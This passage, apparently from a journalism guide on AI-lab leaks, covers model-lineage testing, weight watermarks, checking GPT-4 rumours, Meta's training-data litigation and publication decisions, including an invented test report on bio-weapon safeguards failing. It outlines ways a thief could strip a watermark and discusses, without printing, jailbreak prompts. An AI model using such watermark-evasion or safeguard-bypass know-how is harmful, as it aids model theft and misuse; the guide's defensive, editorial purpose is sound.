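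The test also compares the suspected copy with control models. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with its supposed parent no more often than with that control. The tester declares a link only after rejecting this hypothesis for every control, with a correction for the number of comparisons.

Suppose a suspect model agrees with a laboratory's service on 700 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 640. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time, so the suspect passes the test. If it agreed with the service on only 660, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 17% of the time, and the suspect would fail.

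Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections with more than 600 models, including 483 that developers had derived from others. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the links it reported between a model and its parent were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the links that existed. These figures are for choosing among many possible parents. When the tester named one suspected parent in advance, as would usually be the case with a leak, almost all the reported links were real.

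With more prompts, the method found more real links but also reported more false ones, because it began to pick up weaker similarities that had other causes. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four controls, chosen at random from the more varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported links were real. A medical model, for example, needs other medical models as controls, or ordinary medical language may look like copying.

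The largest of these models had about four billion weights, so the error rates may not apply to a frontier model. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to fool the test, but someone faking a leak would train a model to give similar answers. A reporter who finds that a leaked model's answers closely match those of a laboratory's service therefore has good evidence of a connection, but still has to consider distillation.

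### Forensic watermarks

A forensic watermark is a hidden signal that a laboratory puts into a model's weights so it can recognise copies later. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the laboratory can trace a leaked file to one customer.

In their study of how far thieves could compress a model, Brown and colleagues tested a 128-bit mark that recorded a time and a place, such as a particular data centre. They spread it over many randomly chosen weights in one layer, changing each slightly. With 10,000 weights, their formula changes each by only 6% of the layer's standard deviation. Someone who knows which weights were chosen can read the mark by adding up the changes, because random disturbances mostly cancel out. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second.

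The mark survived fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of its bits were wrong afterwards, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. This result is encouraging, but the test was very mild, since Llemma's additional training was more than 600,000 times as long. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate removal.

A thief could try to remove such a mark by compressing the model heavily or adding random changes to the weights. Someone with two customers' copies could compare them to find weights that the laboratory had marked differently, then average the copies to cancel those differences. Distillation would probably remove the mark completely, because the new model has its own weights. All of these methods take some effort, and most could make the model worse, but there is little evidence about how much damage removing the mark would require.

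The Miqu leak leaves the same uncertainty. Mensch called the leaked copy watermarked, but did not say whether Mistral had read the mark or used it to identify the customer. In *Might consider attribution*, the Hugging Face discussion that Mensch began, one user asked whether the uploader had avoided the watermark by compressing the model. Another replied that the version Mistral gave its partners was already compressed.

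A laboratory can't read a weight watermark if a thief offers the stolen model only as an online service. Zhu and colleagues describe a related method, fingerprinting, for this situation. The developer trains the model to complete a secret random string, then gives the suspected service the start of the string and checks whether it produces the rest.

A missing mark is only weak evidence that a model is fake, because the thief may have removed it or taken a copy from before the laboratory added it. If the mark is clear, it is strong evidence of which copy leaked, but not of who leaked it, since an intruder may have stolen that copy from the customer. The laboratory also holds the secret needed to read the mark, so outsiders may suspect it of choosing a convenient culprit. To address this suspicion, the laboratory can give an independent party a hash of the secret and the list of recipients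 before any leak, then let that party repeat the reading after one.

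## Checking the technical claims in a leaked record

Even a genuine memo can contain false statements. Employees misremember figures and repeat what other teams told them. A number may have been right when it was written but wrong after the team changed the design. Plans can look like facts in a status report, where "30,000 chips" may mean that a manager has asked for 30,000 chips. People also write memos to get things such as a bigger budget from colleagues, which gives them a reason to exaggerate a result or the threat from a competitor. The Google memo of 2023 was real, but the head of Google's own AI laboratory disagreed with its argument.

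### One claim at a time

It helps to split a record into statements that can each be true or false on their own. Suppose a memo dated 3 March contains the sentence "Our new model has 900 billion parameters, trained on 30,000 H100 chips, beats every rival at coding and ships in June." (Parameters are, for this purpose, the same as weights.) A reporter who checks it in July might end up with this:

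| Claim | What the reporter finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 900 billion parameters | No public information about the model's size | Untestable |
| 30,000 H100 chips | The company had bought 50,000 by February | Consistent |
| Beats every rival at coding | A rival's model had scored higher on the same test in January | Contradicted |
| Ships in June | The company released the model on 20 June | Confirmed |

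A claim is confirmed if evidence from outside the memo establishes it, such as an admission by the company or a measurement that anyone can repeat. It is consistent if the evidence fits but could easily exist even if the claim were false. The company in the example might have used 10,000 of its 50,000 chips. Reporters are often tempted to present consistent claims as confirmed. If a claim is untestable, it helps to record what evidence would settle it, in case that evidence turns up later.

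Each claim in a leaked record needs a date, and the evidence used to check it has to come from the same period. If a memo correctly said that a lab's model was ahead of a rival's, and the rival overtook it after the memo was written, the memo would be outdated but not wrong. Likewise, if the lab missed a release date given in the record, that would show only that the plan had slipped.

A paper or patent may show that a laboratory knew of a technique, but not that its product uses it. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing, so a search soon after a leak will miss recent work. The change history of a code repository can show when a laboratory switched designs, but the code may belong to an abandoned experiment, and the usual version-control software lets programmers set the dates themselves. Hardware purchases mostly provide an upper limit on the computing power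 a laboratory had, and that limit can be too low if the laboratory also rented chips.

Anyone with an account can study a model's behaviour, but can draw only rough inferences from it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the computing power behind some undisclosed models from their benchmark scores. For models whose true figures it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method could expose a tenfold exaggeration of computing power in a leaked memo, but probably not a twofold one.

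### The 2023 reports on GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and kept its size secret. On 20 June George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, claimed that it combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each. He discussed this on the Latent Space podcast episode *Commoditizing the Petaflop*. In their episode notes, the hosts asked listeners not to obsess over the GPT-4 part because it was "mostly rumor".

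Three weeks later SemiAnalysis published a much more detailed account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), in which Patel and Wong attributed the information to "many sources" but named none. Only subscribers could read the details, but someone soon posted them on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). Most people therefore know the figures from summaries of the leaked report.

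According to The Decoder's summary, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens for $63 million. The model is a "mixture of experts", meaning it contains several sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. GPT-4 supposedly has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each and uses two at a time. HackerNoon's *The Next Era of AI*, which repeats the same account, adds 55 billion parameters that every token shares. It also lists the hardware as about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days.

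The parameter counts are consistent with each other. Sixteen experts plus the shared parameters total 1,831 billion. Two experts plus the shared parameters total 277 billion, which HackerNoon rounds to 280 billion active parameters.

Hotz's version has half as many experts but almost the same total number of parameters, since 8 × 220 billion is 1,760 billion and 16 × 111 billion is 1,776 billion. Two of the smaller experts together have 222 billion parameters, so Hotz or his source may have counted each pair as one. He also thought that GPT-4 improved its answer over 16 rounds, which could be a garbled memory of the 16 experts. If so, the two accounts probably come from the same information.

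### Checking the arithmetic

There are two ways to estimate how much calculation a training run needed. One starts from the model and its data:

Operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeated passes over the same text. The 6 is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how the weights should change. With 280 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens, the total is about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

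The other starts from the hardware:

Operations = chips × maximum speed × utilisation × seconds

An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second at the usual 16-bit precision. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that goes into useful training. With 25,000 chips running for 95 days at 34% utilisation, the total is again 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The totals match only if utilisation is 34%, so that figure needs its own check. It seems realistic, since *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts utilisation at about 40% for very large 16-bit training runs on newer chips.

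This agreement rules out some mistakes, including one that a careless forger could easily have made. If every token had passed through all 1.8 trillion parameters, the formula would give 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and the chips would have had to run at more than twice their maximum speed. The other figures are therefore possible only if GPT-4 used a small fraction of its parameters for each token.

If the training compute estimated from the hardware matches the estimate from parameters and tokens, that is only weak evidence that the leaked figures are true. The hardware estimate covers a wide range, since 25,000 chips running for 90 to 100 days at 30% to 40% utilisation could perform anywhere from 1.8 to 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. More importantly, one informed author could have derived either estimate from the other. Someone who had heard the number of chips, days and tokens could calculate the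 total operations, then divide by six times the number of tokens to get the active parameters. The estimates would then agree even if the chip count was wrong. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap, but readers cannot tell which numbers came from sources and which were calculated.

The reported cost has the same weakness. Running 25,000 chips for 95 days takes 57 million chip-hours, so $63 million works out to about $1.10 per chip-hour. The cost is probably the number of chip-hours multiplied by a rental price, so it adds no separate support.

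Patel and Wong also argued from the model's speed. To generate each token, a computer has to load every active parameter from memory. They calculated that a server with eight H100 chips could run a conventional model of up to around 300 billion parameters at 33 tokens per second, which is enough for a fast reader, but that a trillion-parameter one would be too slow. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older chips. This supports the claim that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts if it has more than a trillion parameters, but its size is also in question. A conventional model with fewer than 300 billion parameters might have been just as fast.

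### Which reports were independent

Ten articles that give the same number are ten pieces of evidence only if each writer got it independently. Two other people made statements supporting Hotz's claim within a day of it, but it is hard to tell how independent they were. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, records that Mikhail Parakhin, who led AI work on Microsoft's Bing search engine, had hinted at a mixture of models the day before. Soumith Chintala of Meta, a co-founder of the programming tool PyTorch, backed Hotz the same day. Parakhin was the best placed of the three to know, since Bing used GPT-4. Chintala wrote only that he "might have heard the same" and that such information gets passed around. His message makes it more likely that well-connected people were sharing the rumour, but also that they had all heard it from each other.

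Patel and Wong state that SemiAnalysis outlined the design in January 2023, before GPT-4's release. If that is right, SemiAnalysis did not get the basic idea from Hotz, although he could have got it from SemiAnalysis.

Later accounts of the training run differ in a way that helps to trace them:

| Account | Chips | Days | Operations | Utilisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerNoon | 25,000 | 90–100 | 2.15 × 10²⁵ | 34% |
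| Hotz, August 2023 | 25,000 | 90 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 49% |
| Patel and Nishball, June 2024 | 20,000 | 90–100 | 2.15 × 10²⁵ | 42% |

*A Really Big Computer* (geohot, 2023), a post on Hotz's blog, is the source of his figures. He posted it a month after the SemiAnalysis report with the same chip count, so he probably took the count from there. The 2024 SemiAnalysis article lowers the chip count by a fifth but leaves the total unchanged, which suggests that the total did not depend on the chip count or that someone forgot to update the total.

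Epoch AI lists GPT-4's training at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and labels the estimate low-precision. It calculated the figure from the hardware and the length of the run, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the reports of both. Epoch AI was less cautious by December 2025. Its article *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the length of GPT-4's training as 90 to 100 days and mentions only in a note on method that this is an estimate.

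Copying also introduces errors. Longport's *GPT-4 "The Ultimate Revelation"* (2023) turned 1.8 trillion parameters into 18 trillion. The blogger Rickard multiplied Hotz's two figures, 8 and 220 billion, and got 1.2 trillion instead of 1.76 trillion. Someone who took these for separate leaks would conclude that insiders disagreed about GPT-4's size. But the errors also help trace where a claim came from, because two articles with the same unusual mistake almost certainly share a source.

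Two later statements might be independent evidence. Inflection, another AI company, claimed that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's computing power. It had reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations for the weaker Inflection-2. If the newer model used at least as many, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵, somewhat above SemiAnalysis's total. But Inflection may have relied on the same public estimates as everyone else. In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the training of a model with trillions of parameters at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC*. Nvidia made the chips used to train GPT-4, so Huang could have known the real figure, but ZDNET's account does not connect his example to that model.

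OpenAI made no statement when Hotz's claim spread, as The Decoder noted, and it does not appear to have confirmed any of the figures since. None of the main claims therefore counts as confirmed:

| Claim about GPT-4 | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It is a mixture of experts | Consistent | Well-placed outsiders repeated it, and it fits the model's speed |
| It has about 1.8 trillion parameters | Consistent | Both 2023 accounts agree, but may share a source |
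| It has eight experts | Contradicted | The more detailed account, itself unconfirmed, has 16 |
| OpenAI trained it on 13 trillion tokens | Consistent | The number fits the formula, which may be where it came from |
| OpenAI used 25,000 A100 chips | Contradicted | SemiAnalysis later gave about 20,000 |
| The training data included Twitter, Reddit and YouTube | Untestable | OpenAI's own data records would settle it |

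### Meta's training data in court

A lawsuit can force a company to produce records of this kind. In 2023 Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and other authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. One disputed technical fact was whether Meta had obtained the books by "torrenting", which means using BitTorrent. People using this system download pieces of a file from one another and normally upload pieces at the same time.

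An early reference in the case indicated that Meta had not torrented books. Judge Vince Chhabria cited that reference on 13 January 2025 when he let the authors suing Meta add claims about torrenting, according to PayAuthors' *Judge lets authors amend their complaint against Meta to add claims* (2026). The same month, Meta admitted to torrenting LibGen, a "shadow library" that offers free copies of books regardless of copyright, as beSpacific reports. A careful reporter who had marked the torrenting claim as contradicted would have had to change it to confirmed.

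In February the court released unredacted internal Meta emails. PC Gamer quotes one employee who thought that pirated material "should be beyond our ethical threshold" and another who joked that torrenting from a company laptop didn't feel right. On their own, these messages would be poor evidence of what Meta trained on, because a joke about torrenting doesn't identify the files and engineers test many datasets that they never use.

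*Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the June 2025 judgment, gives as facts that Meta downloaded books from shadow libraries through a torrenting network and used them to train several versions of Llama. The court decided that the training was fair use, a legal conclusion that does not change the technical finding.

Publishers Weekly reports that Meta considered spending up to $100 million on licences, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved the use of unlicensed books after negotiations stalled in spring 2023. PPC Land dates the downloads of pirated books from October 2022 to early 2024. By that dating, the first downloads came months before the approval, so the stalled talks don't explain why Meta started downloading them.

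Court records are usually better evidence than an anonymous leak. Meta handed over the messages itself, so there was little doubt about their origin, and each side could challenge the other's account. But a court file contains plenty of argument. PayAuthors, which tracks these cases, labels every item by its source and separates a judge's ruling from a company's filing about itself, a party's argument and an untested allegation.

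The best-known number in the case comes from the authors' filing, which put Meta's downloads through the site Anna's Archive at 81.7 terabytes or more. The filing put an earlier download from LibGen at 80.6 terabytes. The two figures can't be added to measure how much text Meta had, because the later download also included material from LibGen.

Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025) reports the authors' claim that a Meta employee admitted removing copyright information from LibGen's books, in an effort to conceal infringement. The removal and the motive should be assessed separately, since engineers also strip repetitive pages that are useless for training from their data.

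Whether Meta uploaded the authors' books to other people was still in dispute at the end of July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). BitTorrent normally uploads files while downloading them, so the claim is consistent with the downloads, but records of Meta's settings and traffic would be better evidence. Meta has argued that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a lawful download. TorrentFreak's *Uploading Pirated Books via BitTorrent Qualifies as Fair Use, Meta Argues* quotes Meta's lawyer as answering only "to the extent" that the authors can produce evidence, so this was not an admission. The authors and other rightsholders tried to find out how OpenAI and Anthropic had torrented similar data, but a magistrate judge refused, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*.

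A lawsuit against Anthropic produced similar evidence. The *Order on Fair Use* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that the company downloaded at least five million pirated books from LibGen in June 2021 and at least two million from another library in July 2022. The judge drew on expert reports as well as the parties' arguments.

Testimony can settle only part of a question. At a trial in 2026, Elon Musk admitted that his company xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). The admission is credible because it was against his interest. It confirms that xAI used the technique, but a leaked memo stating how much OpenAI output was in xAI's training data would still need checking.

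## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

A reporter who has established that a leaked file is genuine and its main claims are true still has to decide how much of it to publish. A researcher who finds an exposed folder and an official who receives a tip face much the same decision. Deciding part by part usually works best, because the same file can contain both information the public ought to know and information that would mostly help criminals.

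### The choices

| Choice | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Every page matters and none is dangerous | Nobody can undo it, and marks in the text may expose the source |
| Publish excerpts | The exact wording is important evidence | Readers cannot see what surrounded the excerpt |
| Describe the contents | The wording is harmful or could identify the source | Readers have to trust the description |
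| Notify the owner first | The owner can remove a danger before readers learn of it | The owner may start looking for the source |
| Pass it to an authority | Someone needs legal powers to act on it | The authority may keep it secret or do nothing |
| Return or destroy it | The holder has no good use for it, as with customers' conversations | It may be evidence, and other copies may exist |

Most cases combine several of these approaches. Fortune told Anthropic that a store of its drafts was exposed, then published a description of some of the contents. Hacktron's researchers reported how they had gotten into OpenAI's repository and published an account only after OpenAI had fixed the fault in its own systems.

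A reporter can publish a withheld passage later but cannot take back one that thousands of people have copied. That favours caution about anything whose effects are unclear. It doesn't justify withholding a story indefinitely, since people may be exposed to the danger it describes in the meantime. Destroying material is also irreversible, and anyone who knows of a related investigation or lawsuit should ask a lawyer before deleting anything, because doing so may be a crime.

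### Tests for choosing

One way to judge whether publishing a record serves the public interest is to ask whether it could change what readers, customers or legislators decide. Evidence that managers released a model after it failed a safety test would matter to all three. The salaries and job offers that Cathedral says it reached at Anthropic would interest many people but change few decisions.

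The decision to publish a technical detail should depend on what it would newly enable a capable reader to do and how quickly someone could remove the danger. Publishing the exact inputs that defeated a safeguard shows an attacker how to repeat the attack, whereas reporting that the safeguard failed in 30 of 100 attempts shows only that an attack is worth trying. A laboratory may be able to block a set of inputs within days, but it cannot recall model weights once they have been posted. A reporter can nearly always describe what a leaked model does without posting the file.

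Publishers also need to separate the personal data they publish from what they withhold. The executive who approved a release has to answer for it, which is a reason to name them that usually doesn't apply to the engineer who ran the test. Removing a name may not be enough, because a description like "the team's only Finnish engineer" still identifies someone.

A password or access key that still works should not be published. The holder should not test it, because logging in would be a breach. The owner can cancel it within minutes of a report.

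The fewer people who had access to the material, the greater the risk to the source. If 400 employees could open a document but only six could open its appendix, a single quotation from the appendix cuts the number of suspects to six. Sources don't always realise this, so it is worth asking them who else had access to each part.

Information can be more or less public. Withholding a method that is in every textbook achieves nothing, but a post that 50 people have read is much less public than a newspaper's front page. Collecting scattered facts into working instructions may also create a danger that none of the facts posed separately.

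### One file, decided part by part

Suppose a reporter receives a laboratory's 40-page test report. It states that the model's safeguards against requests about biological weapons failed in 30 of 100 attempts, and a covering email shows that an executive released the model two days later. An appendix lists the prompts that worked. The report names the executive and twelve testers, and a footnote contains an access key. As before, 400 people could open the report and six could open the appendix.

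| Part | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate and release date | Publish | Users and regulators can act on them |
| Prompts in the appendix | Withhold | They help attackers, and readers don't need them to understand the finding |
| Executive's name | Publish after asking for a reply | The release was the executive's decision |
| Testers' names | Withhold | They did their jobs, and attackers or angry readers might pursue them |
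| Access key | Report to the laboratory, never print | It may still open something |

The failure rate should probably appear as "nearly a third", in case the laboratory gave each recipient a slightly different figure.

The appendix is the hardest part because telling the laboratory that its prompts have got out would lead straight to the six people. The laboratory wrote the prompts, so it already knows about the weakness, but it may not know about the leak. The reporter can first ask, without revealing possession of the appendix, whether the laboratory has fixed the failures described in the main report. If it has, there is little left to warn about. If it hasn't, and other people seem to have the prompts, the reporter should discuss a fuller warning with the source, who may prefer some risk of exposure to leaving the laboratory unwarned. The key raises the same problem if few people could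 see that footnote, though a lawyer or another intermediary can pass it on without saying where it came from.

The laboratory may ask the reporter to delay publication. Ten days to install a named fix is a reasonable request, and the reporter can check afterwards whether the laboratory used the time. A request to wait until the matter is "fully understood" has no end date. In either case, the reporter should hold back only the details that the fix will make safe to publish. The executive's decision can be reported immediately, because it is no more dangerous to print today than in ten days.

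An official with the same file may be able to demand answers from the laboratory, but usually has much less freedom to publish.

### American law on publishing secrets

American courts rarely grant a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing a classified study of how the United States had made decisions on Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers because the government had not met the "heavy burden" of justifying a restraint.

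That ruling is only a few paragraphs long, and the justices who agreed with it gave differing reasons. Justice Brennan objected that the government had claimed only that publication "could", "might" or "may" cause harm. He accepted a single, extremely narrow exception, and gave the sailing dates of troop transports in wartime as an example. Justice Black thought that courts could never stop the press from publishing news. Justice Douglas agreed with him, and added that many copies of the study existed and that none of the material he had reviewed dated from after 1968. The age of a leaked record should matter for a laboratory too, since a description of defences the laboratory replaced three years ago is much less useful to an intruder than last week's network map.

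The government may still be able to punish publication afterwards, despite the newspapers' victory. Douglas noted that the study contained some information about US communications systems that it was a crime to publish, but the government had not based its request on that law. He also argued that the general section of the espionage statutes, which punishes anyone who "communicates" defence information, did not cover newspapers, because three other sections, including the one on cryptography, expressly mention publishing. Anyone who holds records about government codes therefore has a particular reason to consult a lawyer before printing them.

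The second important case is about material that someone other than the publisher obtained illegally. In May 1993 an unknown person intercepted a mobile phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union discussing a possible strike. One of them talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members. The media received the recording and made it public, and the union officials sued. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the disclosures, even though those who made them had reason to know that the interception was unlawful. The vote was six to three, according to the RCFP, an American organisation that defends journalists' legal rights.

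*Bartnicki* protected the people who disclosed the call because they had taken no part in intercepting it and the call concerned a public issue. A reporter who receives a recording in the post is in the same position. A reporter who lends the source a recorder, supplies a password or explains how to get round an access control has helped with the taking and could hardly claim to be blameless. Requests for more material fall between these cases. Asking an intruder to go back for another document is far more dangerous than asking a source with lawful access for it, because it encourages another crime. Claims against the people who take secrets are a separate matter.

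Some laboratory leaks meet the second condition more easily than others. A recording in which executives discuss hiding a safety failure would be close to the facts of *Bartnicki*, but a training recipe would not, because it has commercial value and contributes little to public debate. The court called the question before it "narrow", so treating the case as a general licence to publish stolen files would be unwise.

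### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known American restraint on technical information dates from 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, U.S. District Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction later that month. He found that the government had met the requirements of the Atomic Energy Act and that parts of the article threatened grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

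The expert witnesses agreed that Morland's information was accurate. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the government's witnesses thought it could help others build a bomb, while the defence's witnesses said that scientists already knew it and that it was in the public domain. Both sides could be partly right if the facts were available separately but Morland had saved readers the work of finding and combining them.

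According to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*, Judge Warren thought that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but that wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". This argument is strong if the two harms are about equally likely, but if they are not, it can justify almost any restraint. If the catastrophe is a million times as bad as the infringement, a restraint is worthwhile only if the article raises the chance of catastrophe by more than one in a million. Warren therefore needed to estimate how much the article would add to what a hostile government could already find out, and the witnesses disagreed about that.

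The injunction did not last. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* reports that other newspapers published the information, the government gave up its case, and the magazine printed the article in November 1979. The Supreme Court never reviewed the case, so it carries much less weight than the other two. It still suggests that a judge may treat dangerous instructions differently from embarrassing history. In the invented test report, the failure rate is closer to the Vietnam study, and the appendix is closer to Morland's article. A newspaper that leaves out the appendix loses very little of its story and gives a court much less reason to intervene.

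### Employees who report dangers

An employee who takes a document to an outsider is in a weaker position than the reporter who receives it. She has probably signed a confidentiality agreement, and she cannot argue, like the media in *Bartnicki*, that a stranger did the taking. Her protection depends mostly on statutes, and before she relies on one she needs to know:

- whether it covers contractors and former staff as well as employees;
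- whom she may tell, since a law that protects a confidential report to an official may not protect a call to a newspaper;
- whether it covers dangerous conduct that breaks no law, which matters in a field with few specific rules;
- whether it protects her if she was reasonable but wrong;
- what she gets if the employer punishes her anyway.

In the United States, her lawyer would start with the immunity provisions of federal trade-secret law and, if the laboratory is Californian, the state's SB 53. A bill still before Congress does not protect her. In the European Union, the lawyer would start with the exceptions in the Trade Secrets Directive, as her own country has adopted it. An exception to trade-secret law may defeat a claim over the disclosure without saving her job. She may be able to keep her job under a ban on retaliation, but that ban may not permit her to hand over documents.

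She can also reduce the risk by copying fewer records. An official who knows the title and date of a test report can ask the laboratory for it, so she may not need to copy it. If she uploads a thousand files to a personal account to support a complaint about one of them, her access log will look much like Linwei Ding's.

If an employee who reported a danger later loses her job, she and the laboratory may give different reasons. The timing is only moderate evidence of retaliation, because someone who reports a danger can also break an unrelated rule. More useful evidence includes dated messages showing when her managers learned of the report, the reason they recorded when she lost her job, and what happened to other employees who broke the same rule without reporting anything. She should keep a lawful record of her own report from the beginning.

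Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 warning about OpenAI's security stayed inside the company at first. After that year's hack, he gave some board members a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to the Reuters article carried by NDTV. A board is a sensible recipient for such a warning because its members can order changes, and telling them does not make the weaknesses public. Other employees also thought OpenAI's security was too lax.

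OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, gave Reuters a different account, saying that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the programme "doing its job". Those actions came years after the memo, so they are little evidence of whether Aschenbrenner was right in 2023. The hack supports his general concern about weak security, though not his specific concern about China.

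A reporter who obtained such a memo would have good reason to publish the warning and the board's response. A list of unrepaired weaknesses would fall in the same category as the prompts in the invented appendix. The title also needs some care, because readers could easily mistake a provocative phrase for a finding that China had already got in.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Delayed disclosure separates warning from method in the same way. Someone announces a danger but withholds the details until others have had time to deal with it. Anthropic and OpenAI did this on an unusually large scale in late 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, which they reported to the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other bodies announced that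 AI companies had disclosed such discoveries, and the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement three days later. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, and that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new post-quantum standards. They promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries, and the names of the affected algorithms.

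The companies say these findings are unrelated to the papers Anthropic had published on 30 November about the lattice mathematics behind the new standards, though the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic handled the papers more openly. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that it showed them to outside cryptographers and the government, then released them for anyone to examine. The main result was a theoretical attack for quantum computers that outperforms older ones only on keys far larger than anyone uses. Because the attack posed no practical danger, Anthropic had little reason to delay publication.

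Even that release leaked slightly early. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi reports that Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on a paper, posted a hash of its title on 29 November, and that someone had worked out the title by the next morning. Nobody can reverse a hash, but a title is short enough to guess. If there are ten billion plausible titles and a computer tries a billion a second, it finds the right one within ten seconds. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string, called a salt, to the title before hashing it. With 128 random bits, the same computer would need about 10²² years to try every possibility. A reporter who wants to prove later that she held a document, without revealing it now, should also publish a salted hash.

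The main argument for delaying publication of the findings is that the repair is slow. OpenAI needed about 14 hours to fix the sign-in fault that Hacktron reported, but replacing a cryptographic method means changing software and equipment worldwide. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order signed in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. If the companies had published a working attack in December, attackers could have used it for years against anyone slow to change. Owners of these systems can start replacing them without knowing how the attack works.

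The delay cannot protect messages that adversaries have already intercepted. The NSA says they are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. If a message intercepted in 2025 must stay secret until 2035, switching to a better encryption method in 2027 will not protect it. An early warning reduces the number of such messages.

There are also serious arguments against the secrecy. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that vague warnings cause panic, and that a rushed migration costs more and may knock out important systems. As he understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy, so they cannot correct mistaken rumours. NIST (2026), the agency responsible for civilian cryptography standards, told organisations to speed up their plans and expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian points out that the agency named no algorithms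 and apparently did not address the private findings.

People therefore tried to infer the details of the withheld discovery from the official advice. The NSA told operators to remove several methods it had not approved, but suggested that a larger version of RSA, an older method, might serve as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, concluded that the discovery might be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was broken, though cryptographers use that word even for attacks that are not yet practical. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice. None of this confirms which algorithm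 is affected, but it suggests that keeping the name secret gave less protection each day.

The companies consulted the US government closely about what to disclose and when, although people in every country use the affected systems. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and had kept them secret to exploit them, but says only people with access to classified information could confirm this. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds, but he thinks it favours secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

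A delay of this kind would be easier to trust if it came with a date or condition for releasing the details, and with reviewers independent of both the companies and the NSA. The companies could also publish a salted hash of their findings now, so that others could later check whether the findings had been changed. A reporter who obtained the full records would have strong reasons to withhold the method but weaker ones to withhold the name of the algorithm, since its users need to know what to replace first. The discovery dates would help an attacker very little, and they would be worth printing if they showed that a company had waited months before telling anyone.

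## Removing leaked material and going to court

A laboratory that finds its confidential files online can ask the host to remove them, ask a court to stop a particular person from using them, sue for money, or report a crime. A removal request is the fastest of these remedies but has the narrowest effect, because the host can take down only its own copies. It can do so within a day, while a judgment against the person who took the files, or against a company that profited from them, may take years.

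| Remedy | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Takedown notice | Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code | About a day after the leak |
| Takedown notice to GitHub | Meta's LLaMA models | 17 days after the leak |
| Temporary restraining order | xAI against its former engineer Xuechen Li | Five days after xAI sued |
| Civil suit | xAI against OpenAI | About nine months, and xAI lost |
| Prosecution | Linwei Ding | Nearly 32 months from the search of his house to his sentence |

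### The US takedown procedure

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998, shields online hosts from damages for their users' copyright infringement if they promptly remove material when they receive a valid notice. A host therefore has a strong reason to remove first and little reason to investigate. The procedure has five steps:

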